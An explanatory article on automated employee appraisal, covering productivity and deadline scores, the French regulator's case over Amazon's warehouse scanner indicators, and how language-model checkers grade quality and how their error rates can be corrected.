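# Automated appraisal of employees from productivity and quality data, and how managers correct its errors

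## What automated appraisal is and what counts as a wrong assessment

Automated appraisal is a rating, ranking or warning about a worker that software produces from work records such as log-ins, scans, closed cases, call recordings and time stamps. Employers use the results to coach staff, set bonuses, assign shifts, and discipline or dismiss people. It is a form of algorithmic management, which the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* defines as the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence, to automate all or part of the tasks that human managers traditionally carried out. The usual safeguard against a wrong score is a manager who can correct it, but a manager's review does not necessarily make the score more accurate.

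In an invented but ordinary case, a team leader at an insurance company opens a dashboard and finds one of her claims handlers marked in red. Last week the handler closed 80 simple claims, for which the company allows 12 minutes each, and 16 complicated ones, at 45 minutes each. That comes to 28 hours of work. She logged 35 hours, so the software scores her at 80%, below the 90% the company requires. But she spent five of those hours training a new colleague, and without them her score would be 93%.

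The 12 and 45 minutes are standard times, the times the company expects the tasks to take. The software uses them to add up different kinds of tasks. The red mark is a flag, which shows that a worker has fallen below the required level. The five hours of teaching are off-system work, which is real work that does not appear in the records used for the score.

These scores usually draw on four measures. Output volume is the number of finished items, here 96 claims. Pace compares the work done with the time it took, which gives the 80%. Quality compliance is the share of work that passes checks, such as whether the handler asked for the right documents and gave the customer the required notices. Timeliness is the share of work she finished on time. An employer may show the four measures separately or combine them into one number.

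### From score to consequence

How a red mark affects the handler depends on how the employer has tied scores to consequences. In the mildest arrangement, the team leader sees the flag, asks about the week, and decides whether to put anything on the handler's file. Other employers let the score take effect unless a manager stops it. For example, a warning letter might go out on Friday if nobody has cancelled it by Thursday. Others let the score take effect without a manager, and a person looks at it only if the handler complains, by which time she may already have lost a shift or a bonus.

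The difference matters in practice when a busy manager does nothing. The handler is unharmed if the score only informs the manager's decision, but receives a warning if the letter goes out by default.

A review is a manager's examination of an automated appraisal, before or after it takes effect. An override is her decision to change the appraisal or set it aside. She can do this in two ways. An output adjustment changes the final score but not the calculation, as when she types 93 over the 80. A process adjustment changes the inputs or weights behind the score, as when she enters the five teaching hours and lets the software recalculate.

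Pan, Froese and Xue (2025), in *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal*, found that the division of decision-making power in an appraisal affected how satisfied people were with it. They ran three experiments in which 1,002 people responded to written scenarios, and surveyed another 321. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because people can be happy with a wrong score or unhappy with a correct one.

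### How common it is

Two large surveys give the best picture, and their headline figures are far apart.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about the software their firms use. Its summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, counts software as an evaluation tool if it sets targets, rewards good performance, sanctions poor performance or keeps a leaderboard. By that definition, 90% of firms in the United States have such tools, compared with 11% in Japan. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain is 35%, with a range from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. Across all six countries, tools that sanction poor performance are less common (14%) than tools that reward good performance (23%).

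*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which interviewed 70,316 people by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the workers, 12% said that a system automatically ranks them against their colleagues, and 13% said that it awards them points, prizes or stars for their performance. Another question found that 7% could have their shifts automatically cancelled or suspended if their rating fell below some minimum. This share ranged from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain.

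Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The OECD counts a firm if it has even one tool, however few of its staff the tool affects. Its definition of algorithmic management also includes software that only collects data about workers. The Joint Research Centre asked workers about their own workplace, and about management tasks that automatic systems sometimes perform "with little or no human input". Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that the broad definition groups a company that only records working hours with one that combines intrusive surveillance with automatic direction and evaluation. Their own method can miss systems, because workers can report only what they know about. About half of their respondents said that their employer had told them explicitly about its digital monitoring, so software probably ranks some workers without their knowledge.

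Workers' survey answers are still the better guide to how common automated appraisal is in Europe, and they suggest that roughly one worker in eight is appraised this way. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) finds that automatic evaluation is most common among clerical workers, and that the sectors with the highest rates are finance, wholesale and retail, hotels and restaurants, and information technology. The workers affected are not mainly couriers and drivers on gig platforms.

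Collecting data that could be used to score workers is more common than scoring them. In the same European survey, 37% of workers said their employer digitally monitors their hours, 12% their calls or e-mails, and 11% their computer use. Monitoring of communications seems to be much more common in the US. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the Trade Union Advisory Committee's (TUAC's) summary of the OECD survey, 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in the European countries and 8% in Japan.

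The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) concludes that most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. Neither survey's list of practices distinguishes scores that wait for a manager's decision from scores that take effect unless a manager steps in, so these figures don't show how many workers depend on a manager intervening in time.

The surveys also don't measure how often the scores are right. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, but nobody compared those decisions with an independent judgement of the same workers. Of the managers using the tools, 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they could not follow the software's logic.

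Using a chatbot to write a performance review is different from automated appraisal, and probably more common among managers. The manager has already formed an opinion and uses the chatbot to word it, whereas in automated appraisal the software produces the opinion. The distinction is less clear when a manager pastes in a year of records and asks for a rating. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports a survey by Headway, a company, in which 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. TechRadar points out that the answers do not distinguish managers who tidied their grammar from those who generated the whole text. A company poll of this kind can show that some managers use AI for reviews, but it is too weak to establish that fewer do so than a year earlier.

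### Wrong compared with what?

To call the flag on the claims handler wrong, someone has to know from a source other than the score how well she worked. That source is the reference assessment, the careful judgement against which a score counts as right or wrong. It might come from an experienced assessor who reads the handler's files for the week and asks where the missing hours went. This assessor has not seen the 80%, because someone who starts from the score may drift towards it.

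A reference lets us distinguish two kinds of error. A wrong flag is a flag on a worker who met the standard, like the handler. A missed case is a worker below the standard whom the system did not flag, such as a colleague who reaches 110% by rejecting every claim that would need a phone call. Wrong flags tend to come to light because flagged workers have reason to protest. The colleague at 110% will not complain about his score, so an employer that counts only complaints will think its system's errors are mostly wrong flags. Where the software gives a score and no flag, the error is a matter of degree. The handler's score, for example, was 13 points too low.

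Any reference can be disputed, though. If the company regards teaching newcomers as part of the handler's job, the flag is wrong. If it had told her to leave the teaching to someone else, the case is much less clear, even though the records are the same. Psychologists who study work have long called this the criterion problem. A chapter in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) says that there is generally no "ultimate" criterion against which to validate a measure of job performance, and that asking a group of workers in the same job how to measure it will show how hard it is to agree. An employer therefore has to decide what it requires before it can check whether its scores are right.

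A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by taking a case with an agreed answer, adding a mistake, and seeing whether a reviewer finds it. This is called a seeded error, and its reference is certain because the tester made the mistake.

### How good a reference is the manager?

In practice the reference is usually the manager's own opinion. Decades of research on ordinary performance ratings, most of it not involving algorithms, give reason for caution about relying on that opinion. A manager who knows the handler and knows about the new colleague can easily assume that the software is at fault when she disagrees with it.

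The simplest test is to have two supervisors rate the same people and see whether they agree. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 between supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they have no such relation. The result can be read as meaning that about half of the variation in a supervisor's ratings is shared with the other supervisor, while the rest comes from that supervisor's own view or chance. If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors asked which of two randomly chosen workers is better would agree about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

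Later studies found higher agreement between supervisors. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that the older figures were too low because some studies compared a direct supervisor with someone else, such as a more senior leader, while most employers want to know how reliable the direct supervisor is. They kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker, and the average rose to 0.65. It was 0.67 for ratings made for research and 0.60 for ratings made in the normal running of the business, which is the relevant figure for a manager reviewing a score. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found an average of 0.65, using 132 samples and a method that limits the influence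 of a few very large studies. They advise against using any single average, because agreement was higher for non-managerial jobs (0.68) than for managerial ones (0.57). Automated appraisal is used mostly for non-managerial jobs, so 0.68 is the fairer figure to compare it with.

Even at 0.65, two supervisors would often disagree, most of all about who belongs at the bottom of the list, where employees get flagged. If each named the ten weakest people in a department of a hundred, they would have about four names in common, on the same bell-curve assumption.

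Agreement between two supervisors also gives only an upper limit on the accuracy of their ratings, because both can be wrong in the same way. Even if their agreement reflected only true performance, and no shared prejudice or office reputation, a reliability of 0.65 would mean a correlation of only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65) between one supervisor's rating and the employee's true performance. A manager's certainty adds little evidence that a rating is accurate. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that raters agree more with their own earlier ratings than with each other's, so a manager who reaches the same verdict twice has shown mainly that she is consistent.

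Averaging the ratings of several independent raters makes a reference assessment more reliable. If one rater has reliability *r*, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For example, if one rater has a reliability of 0.60, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of three has 0.82.

Bommer, Johnson and colleagues (1995), in *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, found a correlation of about 0.39, after statistical corrections, between supervisors' ratings and counted results such as sales or units produced. At that level, the rating and the count would put a random pair of workers in the same order about 63 times in 100. Some of the gap comes from errors in the ratings and the counts, but supervisors may also be weighing teaching, tact or difficult cases that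 the counts leave out. So a manager who reviews scores built from output records should expect to disagree with them often, and the disagreement alone does not show whether she or the score is right.

### Two ways for a review to fail

A manager may accept a wrong score because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or because she lacks the time or records to check it. She may also replace a correct score with a wrong one. Leniency, the tendency to rate people higher than the evidence supports, can cause this, but human ratings are unreliable enough for it to happen even without leniency.

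Both failures affect how many assessments end up correct. Suppose the software assesses 90 workers in 100 correctly and 10 wrongly. A manager reviews all 100 assessments, corrects half of the wrong flags and missed cases, and mistakenly reverses one in ten of the correct results. She has fixed 5 assessments and spoiled 9, so 86 are now correct instead of 90. The review would look successful if the company counted only her 5 corrections.

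Suppose a share *e* of the scores is wrong, and the manager corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Her review improves accuracy only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. This condition counts all errors equally, but an employer may well think a wrongful dismissal worse than an overlooked slacker, and should then weight them differently. With equal weights and one score in ten wrong, the manager has to correct wrong scores at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils right ones.

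## Turning work records into a productivity and deadline score

Managers need to know how the software calculated a score before they can correct it. The arithmetic is easy, but the employer makes a choice at almost every step, and some of those choices determine whether a week's work passes or fails.

In a later week of the insurance example, the company now combines productivity, quality and timeliness into one number and flags anyone who scores below 88. The claims handler has closed 70 simple claims and 20 complex ones.

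### Event logs and available hours

The software starts from an event log, in which each line records a time, a worker, an item and an action, such as "10:42, handler 17, claim 5518, closed". To find that a handler closed 70 simple claims, the software looks up the type of each claim she closed and counts the simple ones.

Counting a claim when it closes is the simplest rule, because closing happens at one clear moment. But a handler who works on a complex claim for two weeks gets no credit in the first week and 45 minutes in the second. The company could instead credit each stage, say 15 minutes for checking the documents, 20 for the decision and 10 for the payment. Her weekly totals would then follow her actual work more closely, but the company would have to keep three standard times up to date instead of one. The company also has to decide whether to count a second closing when a claim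 reopens. Counting it means a handler who makes a sloppy decision can get credit for the same claim twice, while ignoring it gives no credit to whoever repairs the mistake.

Next the software calculates how many hours she had available. Her contract is for 40, but she took four hours of approved leave and spent one hour in a team meeting, which leaves 35. Subtracting each person's actual leave and meeting time is fairer than subtracting the same five hours from everyone, provided that somebody records it. A flat deduction would not require these records, and nobody could raise a score by logging meetings that never happened, but a handler who spent ten hours in meetings would look slow.

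A company can account for work other than claims in two ways. In the earlier week, when the handler spent five hours training a colleague, the company could have subtracted those hours from the time available, which gives 28 / 30, or 93.3%. Or it could have added them to the work done, as if she had earned five standard hours by teaching, which gives 33 / 35, or 94.3%. Addition treats teaching as work done at the expected pace, so it moves everyone's score towards 100%. A fast handler who earned 36 standard hours in 30 would score 120% by subtraction and 117% by addition. Subtraction is better for measuring how fast someone handles claims, because it leaves teaching out of the score, while addition suits an employer that regards teaching as part of the output.

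### Standard times and the productivity ratio

The company could simply count closed claims. The handler closed 90 and the team average was 120, so her score would be 75% of the average.

That count gives a 12-minute claim the same weight as a 45-minute claim. Suppose a typical colleague reached 120 by closing 110 simple claims and 10 complex ones. At the company's standard times, his work comes to 29.5 hours (22 for the simple claims and 7.5 for the complex ones), while hers comes to 29 hours (14 and 15). He did only half an hour more work than she did, although he closed 30 more claims.

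The productivity ratio corrects for this by dividing the standard hours a worker has earned by the hours she had available:

productivity = (number of simple claims × 12 + number of complex claims × 45) / (60 × available hours)

The handler's ratio is 29 / 35, or 82.9%. Her typical colleague, also with 35 hours, gets 84.3%. A raw count of claims can be very misleading, because a handler could earn the same 29 hours with 145 simple claims or with fewer than 39 complex ones. But anyone can check a count, and if the company assigns claims at random so that everyone gets much the same mix, a count ranks people about as well as the ratio does.

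The ratio is only as accurate as the standard times. A company can set them with a stopwatch, as industrial engineers traditionally do. An observer times some workers, adjusts for how fast they seem to be working, and adds an allowance for rest and interruptions. If a handler takes 8 minutes over a simple claim and the observer judges her to be working at 125% of a normal pace, the normal time is 10 minutes. Adding a 20% allowance makes the standard time 12 minutes. The observer can see whether people are cutting corners, but the 125% is a guess, and repeating the timing whenever the forms or the software change is slow.

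The alternative is to take the times from old event logs. This takes little effort and covers thousands of claims, but it turns past habits into the standard. If everyone rushed last year, this year's standard time will be based on rushed work. The standard also depends on which average the company uses. Suppose nine complex claims in ten take 40 minutes and the tenth takes 90. The mean is 45 minutes and the median, the middle value, is 40. The mean includes the extra time for the 90-minute claims, which are real work that somebody has to do. The median leaves that time out, though an analyst may well prefer it because a few odd cases can't distort it. With a standard time of 40 minutes, the handler's 20 complex claims would count as 13.3 hours of work instead of 15, and her productivity would fall from 82.9% to 78.1%.

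The company also has to choose which hours to divide by. The 35 available hours include any time when the handler had no claim open. If her log shows claims open for 31 hours, the company could divide by 31 instead and get 93.5%. This measures how quickly she works on open claims, so an empty queue doesn't lower her score. However, a handler could raise that figure by closing her files whenever she stopped working. Dividing by available hours prevents this, but it counts every gap against her, including those she could do nothing about. It also makes the score depend heavily on the absence records. If her four hours of leave were missing from the software, it would divide by 39 and report 74.4%.

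### The on-time share

Of the 90 claims she closed, 81 met their deadline, so her on-time share is 90%.

This figure covers only closed claims. Suppose another ten of her claims passed their deadlines during the week and were still open on Friday. If the company includes them, she met 81 of 100 deadlines, or 81%. Leaving them out gives her a reason to keep overdue claims open, because closing one lowers her percentage. Including them removes that incentive but counts against her any overdue claims she has just taken over from a colleague on sick leave.

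The company must also decide whether time spent waiting for a customer counts toward the handler's deadline. If it counts the time a customer spends looking for a missing receipt, it holds the handler responsible for the customer's delay. If it stops counting whenever she asks for a document, she can get extra time by asking for one she doesn't need.

An on-time share counts a claim an hour late the same as one a month late. Average days late would distinguish them, but one claim stuck in a legal dispute could make the average for an otherwise punctual week look poor. For routine work with a legal or contractual deadline, where an hour late still counts as late, the share is probably the better measure.

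### Weights

The handler's quality figure is also 90%, which here comes from checks on her files. The company multiplies productivity by 0.5, quality by 0.3 and timeliness by 0.2, then adds the results.

| Measure | Result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.9% | 0.5 | 41.4 |
| Quality | 90% | 0.3 | 27.0 |
| On-time share | 90% | 0.2 | 18.0 |
| Combined score | | | 86.4 |

Software that rounds productivity to 82.9 before applying the weights would show 86.5. Either way, her score is below the threshold of 88, so the system flags her. If the system used the raw count instead of the ratio, her productivity would be 75% and her score 82.5, which is 5.5 points below the threshold instead of about 1.5.

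The weights determine how much extra speed, care or punctuality it takes to raise the score by a given amount. The handler could have reached 88 through any one of three changes alone. She could have done 66 more minutes of standard work, which six simple claims would cover, raised her quality to just over 95%, or met 89 deadlines instead of 81. A handler who understands the formula will probably choose the first option and look for six simple claims.

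Because the formula adds the measures together, a high result on one can also make up for a low result on another. The colleague who reaches 110% productivity by rejecting every claim that would need a phone call might score 70% on both quality and on-time share. His total would be 55 + 21 + 14 = 90, and the system would not flag him. The company could prevent this by setting a minimum for each measure, say 80% for productivity and 85% for the other two. The handler would then pass, and the colleague would fail on both quality and on-time share. Minimums suit requirements that speed should never excuse missing, such as sending legal notices to customers. But they also flag a worker who is excellent on two measures and just short on the third. A milder remedy is to cap productivity at 100%. This would lower the colleague's total to 85 and flag him, but it would also take away the extra credit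 from people who are both fast and careful.

A measure's influence on the ranking depends on how much its results vary between workers as well as on its weight. If everyone gets nearly the same result, the measure can hardly separate one worker from another. Suppose productivity, the on-time share and quality have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average) of 10, 5 and 2 points. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives 5, 1 and 0.6. If the three measures vary independently, the variance of the combined score is 5² + 1² + 0.6², or about 26.4. Productivity accounts for 25 of that, about 95%, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on productivity even though quality has a weight of 0.3.

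Converting each measure into standard deviations above or below the team's average before combining them can make the ranking reflect the announced weights more closely. But if nearly everyone's quality lies between 88% and 92%, the conversion turns a couple of minor faults into a large drop in score. Minimums for each measure seem safer for flagging employees, since they don't depend on how widely the team's results vary.

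### Targets, peers and the threshold

The company's target of 88 is fixed, so the handler can know it in advance, and a colleague's good week can't push her below it. But it doesn't adjust for bad weeks that affect everyone. If the claims system is down for three of her team's 35 hours, someone who normally works at 95% drops to about 87% and misses the target.

Comparing employees with their peers corrects for the outage, because the outage lowers everyone's score together. An employer that flags the lowest tenth would flag two people in a team of twenty that week, as in any other week. It would do so even if all twenty met the standard, and both flags would then be wrong by the definitions used here. In a team that performs poorly, most of the people below the standard would not be flagged. The peers must also do similar work, unlike those behind the 120-claim average, who had an easier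 mix.

A fixed target is a better basis than the team's average for a warning or dismissal, because those decisions depend on whether someone did the job adequately. The average still helps a manager review the flag, because if everyone's score fell in the same week, a broken system is a more likely cause than a lack of effort.

The last choice is how low a score must fall, and for how long, before the system raises a flag. Weekly scores vary for reasons unrelated to how well somebody works. Suppose one handler averages 90 over many weeks and another averages 86, and each one's weekly scores follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. Only the first handler's average meets the company's standard of 88. The table gives each handler's chance of being flagged under three rules, assuming that one week's luck does not affect the next.

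| Rule for raising a flag | Handler who averages 90 | Handler who averages 86 |
|---|---|---|
| One week below 88 | 25% | 75% |
| Two weeks in a row below 88 | 6% | 56% |
| Four-week average below 88 | 9% | 91% |

If one bad week is enough to trigger a flag, the better handler would be wrongly flagged about 13 times a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row removes most of those flags, but the system then misses the weaker handler almost half the time. The four-week average keeps both errors low. However, a worker who starts to struggle may get no help for several weeks, and the company has to keep at least her weekly totals for a month. An employer might reasonably use single weeks to prompt a friendly conversation and the four-week average for anything that goes on a worker's file.

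### The scanners in Amazon's French warehouses

Amazon's French warehouses have used far more detailed records of this kind, and the system led to a six-year legal case. Each worker has a hand-held scanner for storing, fetching and packing goods. According to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a statement by CNIL, France's data protection authority, the company stored a record of every scan and used the records to calculate indicators of each person's work quality, productivity and inactivity.

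The case was mainly about three of these indicators. The "stow machine gun" flagged an error when a worker storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, as a sign of working too fast. "Idle time" marked periods of ten minutes or more in which a scanner recorded nothing, and "latency" marked gaps of between one and ten minutes. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the authority's decision, the system recorded these shorter gaps at the start and end of shifts and breaks. Amazon said that supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations.

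The commentary also describes how Amazon divided work into direct and indirect tasks. The scanner recorded direct tasks (receiving, storing, picking and packing). Indirect tasks, such as moving bins, looking for process errors and training new employees, were only partly recorded. The idle-time signal applied to people assigned to direct tasks, so a worker who stopped to help a newcomer while still assigned to packing could presumably have shown up as idle, much as the claims handler lost credit for her five hours of teaching.

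Supervisors saw these results on their screens as the shift went on, along with each worker's latest error and the number of items scanned in the past hour. Idle time appeared as a blue bar. Amazon said a bar usually meant a technical fault, a worker who had not mastered the task, or too many unauthorised breaks. The bar looks the same in all three cases, so a supervisor has to find the cause to know whether it calls for a repair, training or perhaps a reprimand.

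Amazon also compared workers with their own past. If someone's weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before, or if they built up too much idle time, the company sent an "awareness letter" to discuss whether they needed retraining. Wolters Kluwer adds that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed these letters. Comparing people with their own past is useful because it ignores lasting differences between them, such as age or height, and can reveal a sudden problem early, but it is a poor test of whether their work is adequate. Someone who falls from 110% of the target to 98% gets a letter, while someone who stays at 75% does not, unless another rule applies.

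### The fine and the appeal

The authority's inspectors visited two warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, in November 2019. The two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. On 27 December 2023 the authority fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the warehouses, 32 million euros.

The authority relied on two rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. One lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests", provided they do not override the rights of the people concerned. The other, data minimisation, requires a company to limit the data to what it needs for its purpose. The authority accepted that Amazon needed a scanner system to run its warehouses. But it held that the three indicators were excessive, because workers might have to justify any pause, however short, and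 because Amazon already had plenty of other information to keep its warehouses safe and its orders accurate.

CNIL also objected that Amazon kept all the data and indicators on every worker for 31 days. It argued that a supervisor could coach someone during a shift using live data and a few weekly totals, and that weekly statistics for each person would be enough for appraisal and training. The fine also covered unrelated failings, including poor information for temporary workers and weak password security on the video surveillance.

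During the proceedings, Amazon announced that it would stop using the scan-speed indicator, raise the idle-time limit from 10 minutes to 30, and keep data for 7 days instead of 31. It still contested the decision. Amazon argued, according to Silicon UK, that it needed the scan-speed indicator to ensure that workers properly checked items for damage or other problems before scanning them for shipping. The company appealed in March 2024, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024), and the case went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

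In ruling no. 492830 of 23 December 2025, the court sided with Amazon on all three indicators. According to ACA-Europe's digest of European court decisions, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found that the indicators did not exceed what the company's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

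PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the ruling at more length, showing where the court and the authority differed. The authority had looked at how the indicators, combined, could track almost any interruption in a person's work. The court examined the limits of each one. The scan-speed signal applied to only one of the four direct tasks and put no pressure on anyone to work faster. Idle time began only after more than ten minutes without a scan and did not govern the breaks workers have by law. Latency covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on how much monitoring a worker should have to accept.

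The court agreed with the authority on retention. Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days, whether the purpose was moving people between tasks, giving advice, planning work or evaluating performance. It had not shown why it needed each indicator for that long. The court called this "serious negligence" and set the fine at 15 million euros, which also reflected the failings that Amazon had not contested.

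The judges were deciding whether Amazon could lawfully collect and keep these signals, which is a separate question from how often a blue bar belonged to someone who was working properly. Their ruling that idle-time records are lawful therefore gives a manager no reason to trust those records more.

### Keeping enough records to check a score

The retention ruling makes it harder for managers to correct wrong scores. Weekly totals may be enough to produce an appraisal, as the authority said, but they are often not enough to check one. Suppose the claims handler gets her flag on Monday and protests three weeks later, when she learns that it has cost her a bonus. If the company has kept only her totals, her manager can confirm that 29 standard hours divided by 35 available hours is 82.9%, but can't see whether the software recorded a complex claim as a simple one or whether the system was down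 on Tuesday afternoon. The manager can then only repeat the calculation or rely on the handler's word.

Keeping all records on every worker for longer would solve that problem, but it is close to what the court condemned. Amazon lost because it applied one retention period to all its indicators and could not justify that period for each of them. This suggests that an employer might be able to defend a narrower rule, such as deleting most detailed logs after about a week and keeping the logs that led to a flag until the worker can no longer contest it. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, as the ruling did not approve any such arrangement.

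Even under that rule, the company could investigate only wrong flags, because it would have deleted the detailed logs of everyone it had not flagged, including the colleague who rejects claims to avoid phone calls. To find missed cases, it would also have to keep the logs of a small random sample of unflagged workers and explain to those workers, and if necessary to the authority, why it needs the logs.

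## Scoring quality with automated checks and language models

The claims handler's quality figure of 90% is less certain than the number of claims she closed, but her score treats them as equally certain. The software can count closed claims, but a person or a program has to judge whether she handled each one properly. Companies make that judgement by tracing errors that come to light later, auditing a small sample, or having software inspect everything, and many combine these methods.

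### Where a quality figure comes from

Suppose a customer complains that a payment was 400 euros short, and the claims system shows who calculated it. Tracing errors this way takes little work, because nobody has to read hundreds of good files to find a bad one. It also finds errors that mattered to someone. But errors can take months to surface, and many never do. A customer who is overpaid, for example, will probably keep quiet. Tracing can also blame the wrong person, for instance if one handler typed in the amount and another closed the claim.

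An audit finds errors that no customer has reported, but auditors in contact centres typically review less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). At that rate, an auditor would review four of the handler's 90 files, and one bad file among those four would give her an error rate of 25%.

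Samples are small because auditing is slow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), human graders needed about 24 to 36 minutes to grade one customer-service conversation. They were comparing three versions of each conversation, so an ordinary audit is probably quicker. But at half an hour each, auditing the handler's 90 files would take 45 hours, longer than she spent working on them.

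Software can inspect every file, call or ticket, so a score no longer depends on which ones an auditor happened to pick. The simplest checks apply fixed rules, such as requiring a signed form in each file. They can reliably find a missing form but can't tell whether the handler asked for the right one. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read the contents and try to judge that. Software tends to repeat the same mistake on similar files, so checking more of them doesn't make its mistakes cancel out.

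### How a language model grades a call

A speech recogniser first turns the recording into a transcript. The software then gives a language model the transcript and questions from the company's checklist, such as "Did the agent (the employee) greet the customer?" In the system that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested, the model answers yes or no, rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100, and writes coaching notes on what the agent did well and could improve. The company can then turn the answers into a score, such as 90% for passing nine of ten questions.

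The company has to decide whether a missing legal notice should lower the score more than a missing greeting, and whether to let the model answer "not applicable". If the checklist asks whether the agent apologised for putting the customer on hold, and she never put him on hold, a model that can only answer yes or no may well answer no and take a point off her score.

Some questions are also easier to grade than others. Two people can settle from the transcript whether the handler read out the complaints notice, but they may never agree on whether she showed empathy, and then it is hard to say what the model should have answered. The transcript doesn't show what she did on her screen, so she could pass every question while typing in the wrong bank account.

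A confidence of 90 doesn't mean that the model is right nine times in ten, unless the company has compared the model's answers with human ones and found that to be true. This matters for a company that might plan to send only the low-confidence answers to a person.

### What an imperfect checker reports

Suppose that 5% of files contain an error, and that a checker flags 90% of those files but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The table shows the average results for a batch of 90 files.

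| | Files with an error | Good files | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4.05 | 4.28 | 8.33 |
| Not marked | 0.45 | 81.22 | 81.67 |
| Total | 4.50 | 85.50 | 90 |

The checker marks 8.33 of the 90 files, so it reports an error rate of about 9.3%, nearly twice the true rate. About 51% of its marks are false, because good files outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. Wrongly marking a small share of the good files therefore produces about as many marks as correctly marking nearly all of the bad ones.

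The fewer errors a handler makes, the more likely it is that a mark against her is false. If only 1% of her files contained an error, about 85% of the marks would be false, compared with 18% if a fifth of her files were bad. If a company tested this checker on a set where half the files were bad, only about 5% of the marks would be false, and the company would have far too much confidence in the marks it sees in daily use.

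Checklists give a model more chances to make a mistake. If the model wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and its mistakes on different questions are independent, 40% of perfect calls will fail at least one question on a ten-question checklist. This matters most if the company treats any failed question as a failed call.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the company knows how often its checker makes each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true error rate. Call the reported rate *r*, the share of bad files that the checker finds *d*, and the share of good files that it wrongly marks *f*. If every file were good, the checker would report *f*, here 5%. If every file were bad, it would report *d*, here 90%. The true rate is how far *r* lies along the way from one to the other:

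true error rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. To estimate *d* and *f*, people grade a set of files that the checker has also graded. The set must include files that the checker did not flag, because otherwise nobody would find the errors it missed.

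If this checker produced the handler's quality figure, correcting for the checker's mistakes would lower her error rate from the reported 10% to 5.9%. Her quality would rise from 90% to 94.1% and her combined score from 86.4 to 87.7, still just below the threshold of 88.

However, one week of one person's files is too small a sample for a reliable correction. Even if 5% of her files are bad, the checker could easily mark as few as 4 of the 90 or as many as 12 by chance. The formula would turn 4 marks into an impossible error rate of −0.7%, and 12 marks into 9.8%. For a department with 9,000 files, the corrected rate would usually be within about half a percentage point of the truth, if the company knew *d* and *f* exactly.

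The department can only estimate these two rates. If people grade 100 bad files and 100 good ones to do so, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the department's corrected rate of 5% a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from *f*, because nearly all the files are good. Grading 180 good files and 20 bad ones instead would take the same effort and reduce the margin to about 3.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would require grading roughly 2,300 good files.

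The correction also goes wrong if the checker makes more mistakes on the files it is scoring than on the files people graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting error grows as *d* and *f* get closer. If the true *f* is 3 points higher than the company thinks, the checker above would give a department with a true error rate of 5% a corrected rate of 8.4%. A weak checker that finds 60% of bad files and wrongly marks about 30% of good ones would give 14.5% with the same 3-point mistake.

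The formula corrects a rate but doesn't identify which of the handler's marked files are actually good. Somebody has to open the marked files to find out, but there are only about eight, so this is far less work than reading all 90.

### Agreement with human auditors

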